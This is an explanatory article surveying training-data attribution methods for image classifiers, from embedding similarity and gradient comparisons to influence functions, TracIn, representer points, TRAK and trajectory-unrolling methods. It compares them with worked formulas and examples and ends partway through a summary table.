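# Evaluating training-data attribution and example-based explanations of classifier predictions

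## How training examples are used to explain a classifier's prediction

Example-based explanation uses examples from a machine-learning model's training data to explain its prediction. Someone who asks why a model labelled a photograph "cat" sees one or more training photographs that resemble it or that affected the answer. The technique belongs to explainable AI, a field that at first focused on marking the parts of an input that drove a prediction, such as the pixels of an image. Researchers call the wider family of methods that trace a prediction back to the training data "training data attribution".

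Every such method needs a rule for choosing which examples to show. Researchers have proposed many rules, and these often produce different examples for the same prediction. It is hard to judge which rule is best, partly because their designers were not all trying to answer the same question.

### The classifier and its parts

A neural network can serve as an image classifier, sorting photographs into classes such as cat, dog, frog and airplane. Its developers fit it to a training set of examples $z = (x, y)$, each pairing an image $x$ with a label $y$. The test input is the image whose prediction someone wants explained.

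An image's training label is the one stored in the training set, whether or not it is correct. Its predicted label is the class the network outputs, and its true label is the class it belongs to. These labels can differ. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a network that classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The training examples closest to that image inside the network looked like 6s but had the training label 0, which matches the predicted label but not the true one. These examples give a user a fair idea of how the mistake arose.

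Training adjusts the network's parameters, a long list of numbers written $\theta$. For an image $x$ the network computes a probability $p(y \mid x; \theta)$ for every class and outputs the class with the highest. The loss measures how badly the network does on one example. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(z; \theta) = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta).$$

If the network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss on a cat photograph is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small.

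Many of the methods rely on one of two vectors, the embedding or the loss gradient, which anyone with access to the trained network can compute. The embedding is the vector of activations that the network produces for an image, usually in its last hidden layer. The loss gradient has one entry per parameter, which measures how the loss on one example changes as that parameter changes. Only the loss gradient depends on the example's label, so changing a cat photograph's label to "dog" without retraining the network changes the loss gradient but not the embedding.

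### The form of the explanation

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, phrase the explanation as if the network were speaking: it thinks the image is a cat because "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". To produce one, a program needs a relevance measure $R$, a function that takes two examples and returns a number. The program pairs the test input with the label that the network predicted for it, scores every training example against that pair, and shows the example with the highest score:

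$$\bar{z} = \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} R\big((x_{\text{test}}, \hat{y}_{\text{test}}),\, z\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\hat{y}_{\text{test}}$ is the predicted label, and $\bar{z}$ is the top example. A program can also show the top three or five examples.

The definition uses the predicted label because the user wants to know why the network gave its answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) gives the example of a leopard that a network misclassified as a cheetah. The explanation links parts of the leopard photograph to training photographs of cheetahs. The user can then see that similar spots and body parts confused the classifier, which training photographs of leopards would not have shown.

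Under this definition, the search runs over all classes, so the top example for a "cat" prediction may not be a cat. The definition also allows any function as $R$, even one that compares raw pixels and ignores the network. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, define training data attribution in nearly the same way, as a function that gives each training example a real-valued score for a given test input. They add that researchers call this score an influence, an importance, a representer value or a similarity, depending on the method. Every method outputs a ranked list of training examples, and a user cannot tell from the list which of these quantities produced it.

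A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new image by looking up the stored images closest to it, so it does label an image "cat" because similar images were cats. A standard neural network uses the parameters it learned in training and no stored images when it predicts. Saying that a network labelled an image "cat" because similar images were cats is therefore a reconstruction after the fact, and "because" can stand for at least two different claims.

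### Similarity and influence

One claim is that the finished network treats the chosen training examples as similar to the test input. A researcher can check this without retraining the network by comparing the vectors, such as embeddings, that it computes for a training image and the test image.

The other claim concerns how training shaped the network. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, frame it as a counterfactual, asking what the model would predict if a given training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, in which a researcher deletes the example, trains the model again on the rest, and measures the change in the loss or output on the test input. This change is the example's influence. Since a training set may hold many thousands of examples, retraining for each one takes too much computation,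 and influence functions instead estimate the change from the trained model alone. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive influence score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it would raise that confidence.

A training example can be nearly identical to the test input and still have almost no influence on the prediction. Suppose that the training set contains twenty almost identical photographs of one cat, taken in a burst, and that the test input is the twenty-first. A search for the closest embedding will return one of the twenty. Deleting that photograph and retraining hardly changes the prediction, because the other nineteen still affect the parameters in the same way. Deleting all twenty might well change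 it, so the group can have influence even when no single photograph does. The formula that Koh and Liang use includes a term for this effect, which they describe as the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal.

A training example can also influence a prediction without resembling the input being classified. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each, and examined one photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly. The first model was a support vector machine that compares images by their pixels. Its influential examples were close to the test image, with nearby fish mostly helping the prediction and nearby dogs mostly hurting it, so searching by similarity or by influence would have returned much the same pictures. The second was Inception v3, a deep network already trained on other photographs, of which they retrained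 only the top layer. For this model, both fish and dogs could help or hurt the prediction, and some of the most helpful images were dogs whose representations in the model were very different from that of the test fish. This single test image shows that similarity and influence can pick out different training examples in a deep network, but not how often this happens.

Three related ideas differ from both. A prototype is a representative case that a network learns and compares with each new input. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), for example, an image is classified as a "3" because it resembles a prototypical 3. A counterfactual input is a version of the test input altered so that it receives a different label, such as a cat photograph changed just enough that the network labels it "dog". Data valuation assigns each training example a value for its contribution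 to the model's overall performance rather than to a particular prediction.

### Where the two questions came from

The interest in similarity grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a problem by retrieving similar past cases and reusing their solutions. The retrieved cases can also serve as an explanation of the program's answer. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) extended this practice to neural networks and decision trees. They used the trained model as a distance measure to find the training cases closest to the one being explained. According to Keane and Kenny, the network predicted deaths from pneumonia. To explain a prediction, the program computed the Euclidean distance between the patient's hidden-layer activations and those of every training patient, then returned the nearest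 patients. Many later methods compare embeddings in this way. Caruana and colleagues had medical users in mind but reported no user trials or detailed results.

At about the same time, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also paired networks with case retrieval, but compared inputs instead of hidden activations. In one of their schemes, they set an input feature to zero and measured how much the network's output changed, averaged over the training set. Features that changed the output more counted for more in the search for similar cases. Later authors mostly overlooked this work, according to Keane and Kenny, who checked 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct systems that paired a network with case retrieval to explain the network.

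Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, provided early evidence that explanations showing cases score significantly better with users than explanations showing rules. Their program predicted blood-alcohol levels using case-based reasoning, so the result is evidence about how people receive cases but tells us little about explaining neural networks. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, applied case-based explanation to opaque models. They varied the features of the case in question, used the network to label each variant, and fitted a simple linear model to the labels. The linear model's coefficients determined which features the search weighted most heavily around that case.

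The idea of influence comes from statistics, where R. Dennis Cook and others studied in the 1970s and 1980s how much a fitted model changes when an analyst drops one data point. They usually worked with linear models and small datasets (one experiment had 24 points and 10 parameters). Koh and Liang brought this to neural networks with approximations that make the calculation feasible. Their evidence on deep networks was narrower than the paper's reputation might suggest. They trained only the top layer of Inception, which, as they acknowledge, amounts to fitting a logistic regression on ready-made features, and the convolutional network they retrained to check their estimates had 2,616 parameters.

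Hanawa and colleagues brought the two lines of work together by testing embedding comparisons and influence functions side by side. They accepted that different types of explanation need different measures and limited their study to explanation by similarity. They therefore evaluated influence functions for a purpose Koh and Liang had not designed them to serve.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

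In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two criteria for a good explanation that they found other researchers often confused. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the reader. Keane and Kenny recount a related distinction from case-based reasoning, between explaining how a system reached an answer and explaining why the answer is a good one.

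It is easy to build a plausible explanation that is unfaithful. Suppose the network answered "cat" because of the sofa the cat was lying on. A program that compares raw pixels might still find a training photograph of a similar cat in a similar pose, and the user would probably accept it. The program doesn't examine how the network works, so it would pick much the same photograph for any other network that gave the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful possibly the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the program reached it.

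A training example can also contribute to a prediction without seeming to explain it. If Koh and Liang's estimates are right, one of their dog photographs helped the network to recognise a fish, but most people would think something had malfunctioned if they were shown that photograph as the reason for the answer "fish".

Asking people to rate explanations does not reveal which ones are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not reveal faithfulness either. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions shown with highlighted punctuation and would catch more errors, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.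 The same would happen with training examples if a program showed sharp photographs for correct predictions and blurred ones for mistakes.

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility is worth pursuing. Hanawa and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement, arguing that people who see an explanation that looks broken will start to ignore the model even when its predictions are accurate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues instead that plausibility belongs to the explainer's motives, and that designing AI explanations to be convincing raises an ethical problem. Hanawa and colleagues have a practical point, since people learn nothing from an explanation they dismiss. But a test that rewards plausibility can penalise a measure for a result that is true but odd, such as the helpful dog.

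Faithfulness is itself hard to define. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they call for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment. Training examples add another ambiguity, since "how the model reached its prediction" may mean the computation it ran on the test input or the training that set its parameters. A comparison of embeddings can at best be faithful to the computation, while influence is a claim about the training. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with researchers relying on indirect tests that make different assumptions and lead to conclusions that vary with the task and the model.

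## How relevance measures score training examples

The simplest relevance measures compare the test input with each training input, directly or through the network's embeddings. Others compare loss gradients, which also depend on the labels. The measures that require the most computation use a record of the whole training run or train many networks.

In all the formulas, $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ is the $i$-th of $N$ training examples, and $\hat\theta$ denotes the trained parameters. The loss gradient at $\hat\theta$ is $g_i$ for $z_i$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ for the test input paired with its predicted label.

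### Comparing inputs and embeddings

A similarity measure first turns each input into a vector $\phi(x)$. Hanawa and colleagues use three kinds of vector: the raw input, the embedding from the last hidden layer, and the activations of all hidden layers joined end to end. They compare each kind in three ways:

$$R_{\ell_2} = -\|\phi(x_{\text{test}}) - \phi(x_i)\|^2, \qquad R_{\text{dot}} = \langle \phi(x_{\text{test}}), \phi(x_i)\rangle, \qquad R_{\cos} = \frac{\langle \phi(x_{\text{test}}), \phi(x_i)\rangle}{\|\phi(x_{\text{test}})\|\,\|\phi(x_i)\|}.$$

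The minus sign in the first formula gives the nearest example the highest score. The dot product grows when two vectors point in similar directions and when either gets longer. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction.

These three comparisons can rank training examples differently, even when the embeddings have only two dimensions. Suppose the test input's embedding is (2, 1) and three training embeddings are (2, 2), (6, 3) and (9, 0). Distance ranks (2, 2) first because it is only 1 unit away. Cosine similarity ranks (6, 3) first because it points in the same direction as the test embedding. The dot product ranks (9, 0) first, with a score of 18, compared with 15 for (6, 3) and 6 for (2, 2). An exact copy of the test input would have a dot product of only 5, lower than all three.

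None of these measures uses labels directly, but labels affect the embeddings because the network learned its embeddings by fitting labelled data. A high score means only that two inputs are alike in the chosen representation.

This method takes little compute because a program runs the network only once on each training example, stores the vectors, and then searches them for each new test input. The researcher has to choose which layer to use, with no obvious principle for choosing.

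### Comparing gradients

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, proposed a measure that avoids this choice. They treat two inputs as similar if changing the network's output on one would also change its output on the other. Take a network $f$ with a single number as its output. To raise $f(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, they move the parameters by $\varepsilon \nabla f(x) / \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. The output on another input $x'$ then changes by about

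$$\varepsilon\, \frac{\langle \nabla f(x'), \nabla f(x)\rangle}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

If the fraction is near 1, the network can hardly treat the two inputs differently. If it is near 0, changing the output for one input barely affects the output for the other. The fraction depends on which input comes first, so Charpiat and colleagues also define two symmetric versions, the dot product and the cosine similarity of the two gradients. They prove that if the cosine is 1, a network with a standard last layer gives both inputs the same output.

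This measure is closely related to embeddings. In a network that doesn't reuse its weights, each weight's entry in the gradient is an activation multiplied by how strongly the neuron that receives it affects the output. The dot product of two gradients therefore compares activations from every layer, emphasizing those that matter for the outputs. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its gradient sums these products over the positions. Two images can then have similar gradients without having similar activations at each position.

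Hanawa and colleagues adapt the idea by using gradients of the loss instead of the output. Imagine one more training step on $z_i$, with a small step size $\eta$. It moves the parameters from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta - \eta g_i$, and the loss on the test input becomes approximately

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta - \eta g_i) \approx \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta) - \eta \langle g_{\text{test}}, g_i\rangle.$$

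Grad-Dot is the product in the last term, and Grad-Cos is the same product divided by both lengths:

$$R_{\text{GD}} = \langle g_{\text{test}}, g_i\rangle, \qquad R_{\text{GC}} = \frac{\langle g_{\text{test}}, g_i\rangle}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g_i\|}.$$

A high Grad-Dot score means that another training step on $z_i$ would make the network more confident in its prediction. A high Grad-Cos score means that training on either example would move the parameters in nearly the same direction, regardless of how far.

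Loss gradients depend on the labels, which Charpiat and colleagues had deliberately left out. They objected that similarity would then depend on the loss function used in training, and that when labels are noisy, the loss gradients left at the end of training point in random directions. The second objection is a real concern for Grad-Cos, which gives a tiny leftover gradient the same weight as a large one. But a measure without labels scores a cat photograph the same whether it is labelled "cat" or "dog", although training on it with one label or the other would have opposite effects on a "cat" prediction.

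Researchers have also used Charpiat's name for more than one formula. The version in *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) uses output gradients and divides only by the length of the training example's gradient, so the paper's results for it are not results for Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos.

Gradients take up far more space than embeddings because they have one entry per parameter. For a network with 2.2 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the gradients would contain 110 billion numbers, or about 440 gigabytes at four bytes each. A common remedy is to multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens each gradient to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers and roughly preserves dot products. Yolcu and colleagues did this for a ResNet-18 image classifier because computing dot products of the full gradients took too long. The random matrix also uses a lot of memory.

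### Adding up effects over the training run

Grad-Dot describes a hypothetical training step on the finished network. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, concerns the steps that training actually took. In its ideal form, the program measures the loss on the test input before and after every step that used $z_i$, and adds up the reductions:

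$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z_i} \big[\ell(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_t) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_{t+1})\big].$$

If each training step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up to the total decrease in test loss over the course of training.

The ideal form is impractical because nobody knows the test inputs during training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that training on one example at a time would be far too slow. Real training steps use batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the examples in a batch. Garima and colleagues solve this with the approximation behind Grad-Dot. The batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so each example gets its own share of the dot product.

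Replaying every step would still take too long, so the practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j \,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z_i; \theta_{t_j}),\, \nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_{t_j}) \big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta_j$ is the step size used before checkpoint $j$. With $k$ checkpoints, the score requires $k$ gradients for each training example, about $k$ times as much computation as Grad-Dot. Garima and colleagues made this practical on a 56-layer network by using only the last layer and one checkpoint in every thirty.

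They checked both approximations on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The dot products had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at individual steps, so using them introduced little error. The choice of checkpoints mattered more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one, because the loss flattens late in training and the gradients become small. Grad-Dot is TracInCP with only the final checkpoint, so it may be a poor substitute for the full sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints can reduce TracIn's accuracy.

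Leave-one-out retraining gives each of the twenty near-identical cat photographs an influence close to zero, but TracIn gives each one credit for the loss it removed when training used it. Garima and colleagues call the leave-one-out counterfactual inferior here because it misses the joint effect of the copies, but it correctly measures the effect of removing a single photograph. TracIn also misses something, since it records the immediate effect of a step and ignores whether later steps strengthened or undid that effect.

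### Supporting and opposing examples

A supporting example raises the network's confidence in the prediction, and an opposing example lowers it. Garima and colleagues call them proponents and opponents, while Koh and Liang call them helpful and harmful. For measures that use loss gradients, a positive score usually marks a supporting example and a negative score an opposing one.

The sign of a score depends on which label the program uses to compute the test loss. For the leopard that a network misclassified as a cheetah, a training photograph of a cheetah probably made the network more confident in "cheetah", so it supports the predicted label. If the program uses the true label, "leopard", the same photograph counts as an opposing example. Garima and colleagues therefore warn that their signs match those of another method, representer points, only when the classifier is right. Representer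 points explain the score of the predicted class, whereas Garima and colleagues used the true label to compute the loss in their experiments.

A program that shows only the highest-scoring example will never show one that strongly opposes the prediction. To find opposing examples, it must use the lowest scores or rank examples by absolute value.

Similarity measures have no opposing examples in this sense. The photograph with the lowest embedding similarity to a cat may be an airplane that had no effect on the prediction. A near-copy of the cat mislabelled "dog" would rank near the top by embedding similarity, but Grad-Dot would probably give it a large negative score.

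### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what leave-one-out retraining would find, without retraining. They start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(z_i; \theta)$. The derivation gives one example a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimizes again:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell(z_i; \theta)\big].$$

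The gradient is zero at this new minimum:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z_i; \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the new parameters lie close to the old ones, where $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) = 0$. Expanding around $\hat\theta$ and dropping terms of order $\varepsilon^2$ gives

$$H(\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta) + \varepsilon g_i \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_i.$$

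The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the parameter change by the test gradient gives the change in test loss, $-\varepsilon\, g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$. Deleting an example takes away its weight of $1/N$, so $\varepsilon = -1/N$ and

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i,$$

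where $\hat\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters trained without $z_i$. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every example, so the measure leaves it out:

$$R_{\text{IF}} = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

A high score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the predicted label. Some authors report the effect of adding weight instead, which reverses the sign.

The influence function differs from Grad-Dot only by the inverse Hessian, but this can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose a model has two parameters. The loss curves steeply along the first, with a second derivative of 10, and gently along the second, with 0.1. The test gradient is (1, 1), example A has gradient (1, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 0.5). Grad-Dot gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5, while the influence function gives A 0.1 and B 5. Removing A barely changes the first parameter because the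 rest of the training data strongly constrains it, but removing B changes the second parameter more because little else constrains it.

The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a minimum, that the Hessian $H$ has an inverse, and that the change is small enough for a first-order approximation. Garima and colleagues argue that training rarely brings deep networks close enough to a minimum to rely on the first assumption. The second often fails too, because large networks usually have directions in which the loss is flat and $H$ cannot be inverted. A common fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. As this constant grows, the ranking approaches that of Grad-Dot.

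The other obstacle is the Hessian's size, which reaches almost five trillion entries for a network with 2.2 million parameters. Programs avoid building it by solving $H s = g_{\text{test}}$ for the vector $s$, which they then multiply with every training gradient. The conjugate gradient method solves this equation using only products of $H$ with a vector, which a program can compute without storing $H$. Another method estimates $s$ from a long series of such products on small random batches. Even so, Yolcu and colleagues note that one test input can take hours. Hanawa and colleagues gave no class-matching results for influence functions on MobileNetV2, which had 2.2 million parameters, because the calculation took too long even with conjugate gradients.

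Many researchers therefore treat every layer except the last as fixed, which ignores any effect an example had on the earlier layers. Others keep all the layers but simplify the Hessian. K-FAC, for instance, treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of the matrix with two much smaller matrices.

**Relative influence.** Some examples have a large influence on almost every prediction, often because they are unusual or mislabelled. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) designed relative influence to find examples with a specific effect on the test input. As Hanawa and colleagues describe it, the measure limits how much an example may change the loss across the data as a whole. The formula is the cosine similarity of the gradients after multiplication by $H^{-1/2}$:

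$$R_{\text{RIF}} = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\sqrt{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}}\;\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i}}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary influence score. The first square root is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second is large for training examples that have large effects in general, so dividing by it moves them down the ranking. It also adds computation, because the program must compute it for every training example and not only for the test input.

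**The Fisher kernel.** Khanna and colleagues (2019) replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $I$:

$$R_{\text{FK}} = g_{\text{test}}^\top I^{-1} g_i.$$

The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Computing it requires products of gradients but no second derivatives. It has no negative eigenvalues, even away from a minimum, but it can still need damping before it can be inverted. For a classifier that fits its data well, it is often close to the Hessian, so the Fisher kernel and influence functions produce related rankings. The two methods also require similar amounts of computation.

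### Dividing the output into contributions

Another group of methods replaces the network's last layer with one whose output is a sum over training examples. A classifier's last layer usually computes a score $w_c^\top h(x)$ for each class $c$, where $h(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ and $w_c$ is a list of weights.

**Representer points.** Yeh and colleagues (2018) retrain this layer until it converges, with a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on the size of all its weights $W$, and leave the earlier layers alone. At the minimum, the penalty's gradient exactly balances the gradient of the average loss. Rearranging that balance gives

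$$w_c = \sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_{ic}\, h(x_i), \qquad \alpha_{ic} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\frac{\partial \ell(z_i)}{\partial s_c},$$

where $s_c$ is the score for class $c$ on example $z_i$. The score for a test input is therefore a sum with one term per training example, and each term is that example's relevance:

$$w_c^\top h(x_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_{ic}\, \langle h(x_i), h(x_{\text{test}})\rangle.$$

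The embeddings determine how similar the inputs are, and $\alpha_{ic}$ accounts for the label. With cross-entropy loss, $\alpha_{ic}$ is positive if the example's training label is $c$ and negative otherwise. Its magnitude is proportional to the remaining error, so examples that the network fits badly get more weight. A cat photograph to which the network gives a "cat" probability of 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one at 0.9.

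The contributions add up exactly, but they describe the retrained layer, which may behave differently from the original. They also don't estimate influence. Deleting an example would remove its term and change the other terms too, because retraining without it would give the layer different weights.

**DualView.** Yolcu and colleagues instead replace the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that tries to separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible. They chose it because theoretical work suggests that gradient descent on cross-entropy loss tends towards such wide-margin solutions, although the proofs hold only for certain networks and conditions. The surrogate's weights solve

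$$\min_W\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 + K\sum_{i=1}^N \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{y_i}^\top h(x_i) - w_j^\top h(x_i) \geq 1 - \xi_i \;\text{ for all } j \neq y_i,$$

with every $\xi_i \geq 0$. Each example should score at least one unit higher for its own class than for any other, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which it falls short. Solving the problem also yields a number $\lambda_{ij} \geq 0$ for each example $i$ and class $j$. It is positive only when the requirement to separate example $i$ from class $j$ actually constrains the solution. The relevance of example $i$ to a prediction of class $c$ is

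$$R_{\text{DV}} = \begin{cases} \sum_{j\neq c} \lambda_{ij}\,\langle h(x_i), h(x_{\text{test}})\rangle & \text{if } y_i = c,\\[2pt] -\lambda_{ic}\,\langle h(x_i), h(x_{\text{test}})\rangle & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Examples that are clearly on the correct side of the margin get a score of zero, so a user sees a short list instead of thousands of small contributions. The constant $K$ controls how strict the margin is and therefore how many examples get a nonzero score. Yolcu and colleagues caution that too few examples may not capture everything the network does.

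Many networks set negative activations to zero, so their embeddings often have no negative entries. In that case, only examples labelled $c$ can have a positive score under DualView or representer points. The formula itself then makes the top-scoring example's label match the prediction.

Once the program has fitted the support vector machine, explaining a prediction takes only dot products of embeddings. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025) presents the current version of the method, renamed DualDA. It reports explanations up to 4,100,000 times faster than the original influence functions and up to 11,000 times faster than their most efficient approximation. These are best cases, measured by the method's developers. The new version also adds XDA, which marks the features of the training and test inputs that make an example relevant.

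### Predicting the result of retraining

The remaining methods estimate how the network's output would change if the training set were different. They vary in how much retraining they involve.

**Datamodels.** The most direct approach is to retrain many times on different subsets of the data. Ilyas and colleagues (2022) train a network on each of many random subsets of the training set and record its output on the test input. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's score is its coefficient in the regression. A positive coefficient means that networks trained with the example tend to favour the class more than networks trained without it. Each network supplies only one data point for the regression, so the method needs a very large number of networks.

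**TRAK.** Park and colleagues (2023) look for the same kind of linear prediction with far fewer networks. TRAK treats a trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. For each example, the program computes the gradient of the log-odds of the correct class and shortens it with a random projection to a vector $\varphi_i$. It then applies a formula much like the influence function:

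$$R_{\text{TRAK}} \approx (1 - p_i)\; \varphi_{\text{test}}^\top \Big(\sum_j \varphi_j \varphi_j^\top\Big)^{-1} \varphi_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to example $i$'s training label, so well-fitted examples receive less weight. The matrix is small enough to invert because the vectors are short. The program repeats the calculation on several independently trained networks and averages the results. Yolcu and colleagues point out that datamodels and TRAK describe how a training procedure behaves on a given input, not how one particular network does. A user who wants to understand a specific network may therefore get an answer about networks trained the same way.

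**SOURCE.** A different approach follows a change through a single training run, which researchers call unrolling. Suppose that a program left $z_i$ out of the update at step $t$ alone. The omission would shift the parameters slightly, and every later step would alter that shift. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard estimate of the resulting change in the final test loss:

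$$\eta_t\, \nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_s H_s)\Big] \nabla\ell(z_i; \theta_t).$$

In this formula, $I$ is the identity matrix, $T$ is the number of steps, and $H_s$ is the Hessian at step $s$. The product in brackets carries the shift forward to the end of training, which TracIn does not do. As *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024) explains, this approach doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it can account for the learning-rate schedule and when each example appeared. But it requires storing the parameters from every step.

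SOURCE avoids this storage by dividing the run into a few segments. According to Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, which presents a software library for data attribution, the method treats the Hessian and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. The effects of $m$ steps then add up to a simple expression:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \eta\,(I - \eta H)^k g_i = \big[I - (I - \eta H)^m\big] H^{-1} g_i.$$

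This expression links two of the earlier measures, Grad-Dot and the influence function. After a few small steps, it is about $\eta m\, g_i$, and its product with the test gradient gives the same ranking as Grad-Dot. After very many steps near a minimum, it approaches $H^{-1} g_i$, and the same product gives the influence function. A real training run falls between these extremes. It quickly gets close to the influence-function value in directions where the loss curves steeply, but may never reach it in flat directions.

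**MAGIC.** Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the effect through the whole training run without treating anything as constant. Their method gives every training example a weight, initially 1, and regards the final test loss as a function of these weights. In ordinary training, backpropagation works backwards through the layers of a network to find how each parameter affects the loss. MAGIC works backwards through the steps of the training run in the same way to find how each example's weight affects the final test loss, so one backward pass scores all the training examples. To save memory, it stores only some intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed. For a run of $n$ steps, the original scheme stores a number of states proportional to $\log n$ and requires computation proportional to $n \log n$. Quirke and colleagues offer an alternative that stores about $\sqrt{n}$ states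 and requires computation proportional to $n$.

The derivative that MAGIC computes is exact for that run, apart from rounding errors. But removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, and the derivative predicts the effect of such a large change accurately only if the loss responds almost linearly to the weight. MAGIC also requires a training run that can be repeated. Quirke and colleagues note that if a downloaded model comes with only its final parameters, neither MAGIC nor SOURCE can analyse its original training, though both can analyse any further training the user does.

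A formula can also describe the wrong training procedure. Deng and colleagues found that existing unrolling methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent, while most modern networks train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. With AdamW, removing an example also changes those averages, and the step does not change in proportion to the gradient. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that tracks the averages, and its scores agreed better with the results of retraining in all four settings they tried.

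Programs often predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores. Quirke and colleagues explicitly assume that effects add, because testing every possible subset of $N$ examples would take $2^N$ training runs. This assumption can fail for near-copies such as the twenty cat photographs, whose joint effect may be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Datamodels also describe the combined effect as a sum, but they are less prone to this problem because their scores come from networks trained without large parts of the data.

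### Properties of the measures

The table lists the question each measure is used to answer. "Uses labels" refers to whether the score itself uses the training labels. The computational requirements exclude training the original network unless a method needs more than one trained network.

| Measure | Question it answers | Uses labels | Normalizes vector length | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
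| Negative squared distance | Which training input lies closest to the test input? | No | No | One network pass per training example; none for raw inputs |
| Cosine similarity | Which training vector points most nearly in the same direction? | No | Yes | As for distance |
| Dot product | Which training vector has the largest product with the test vector? | No | No | As for distance |
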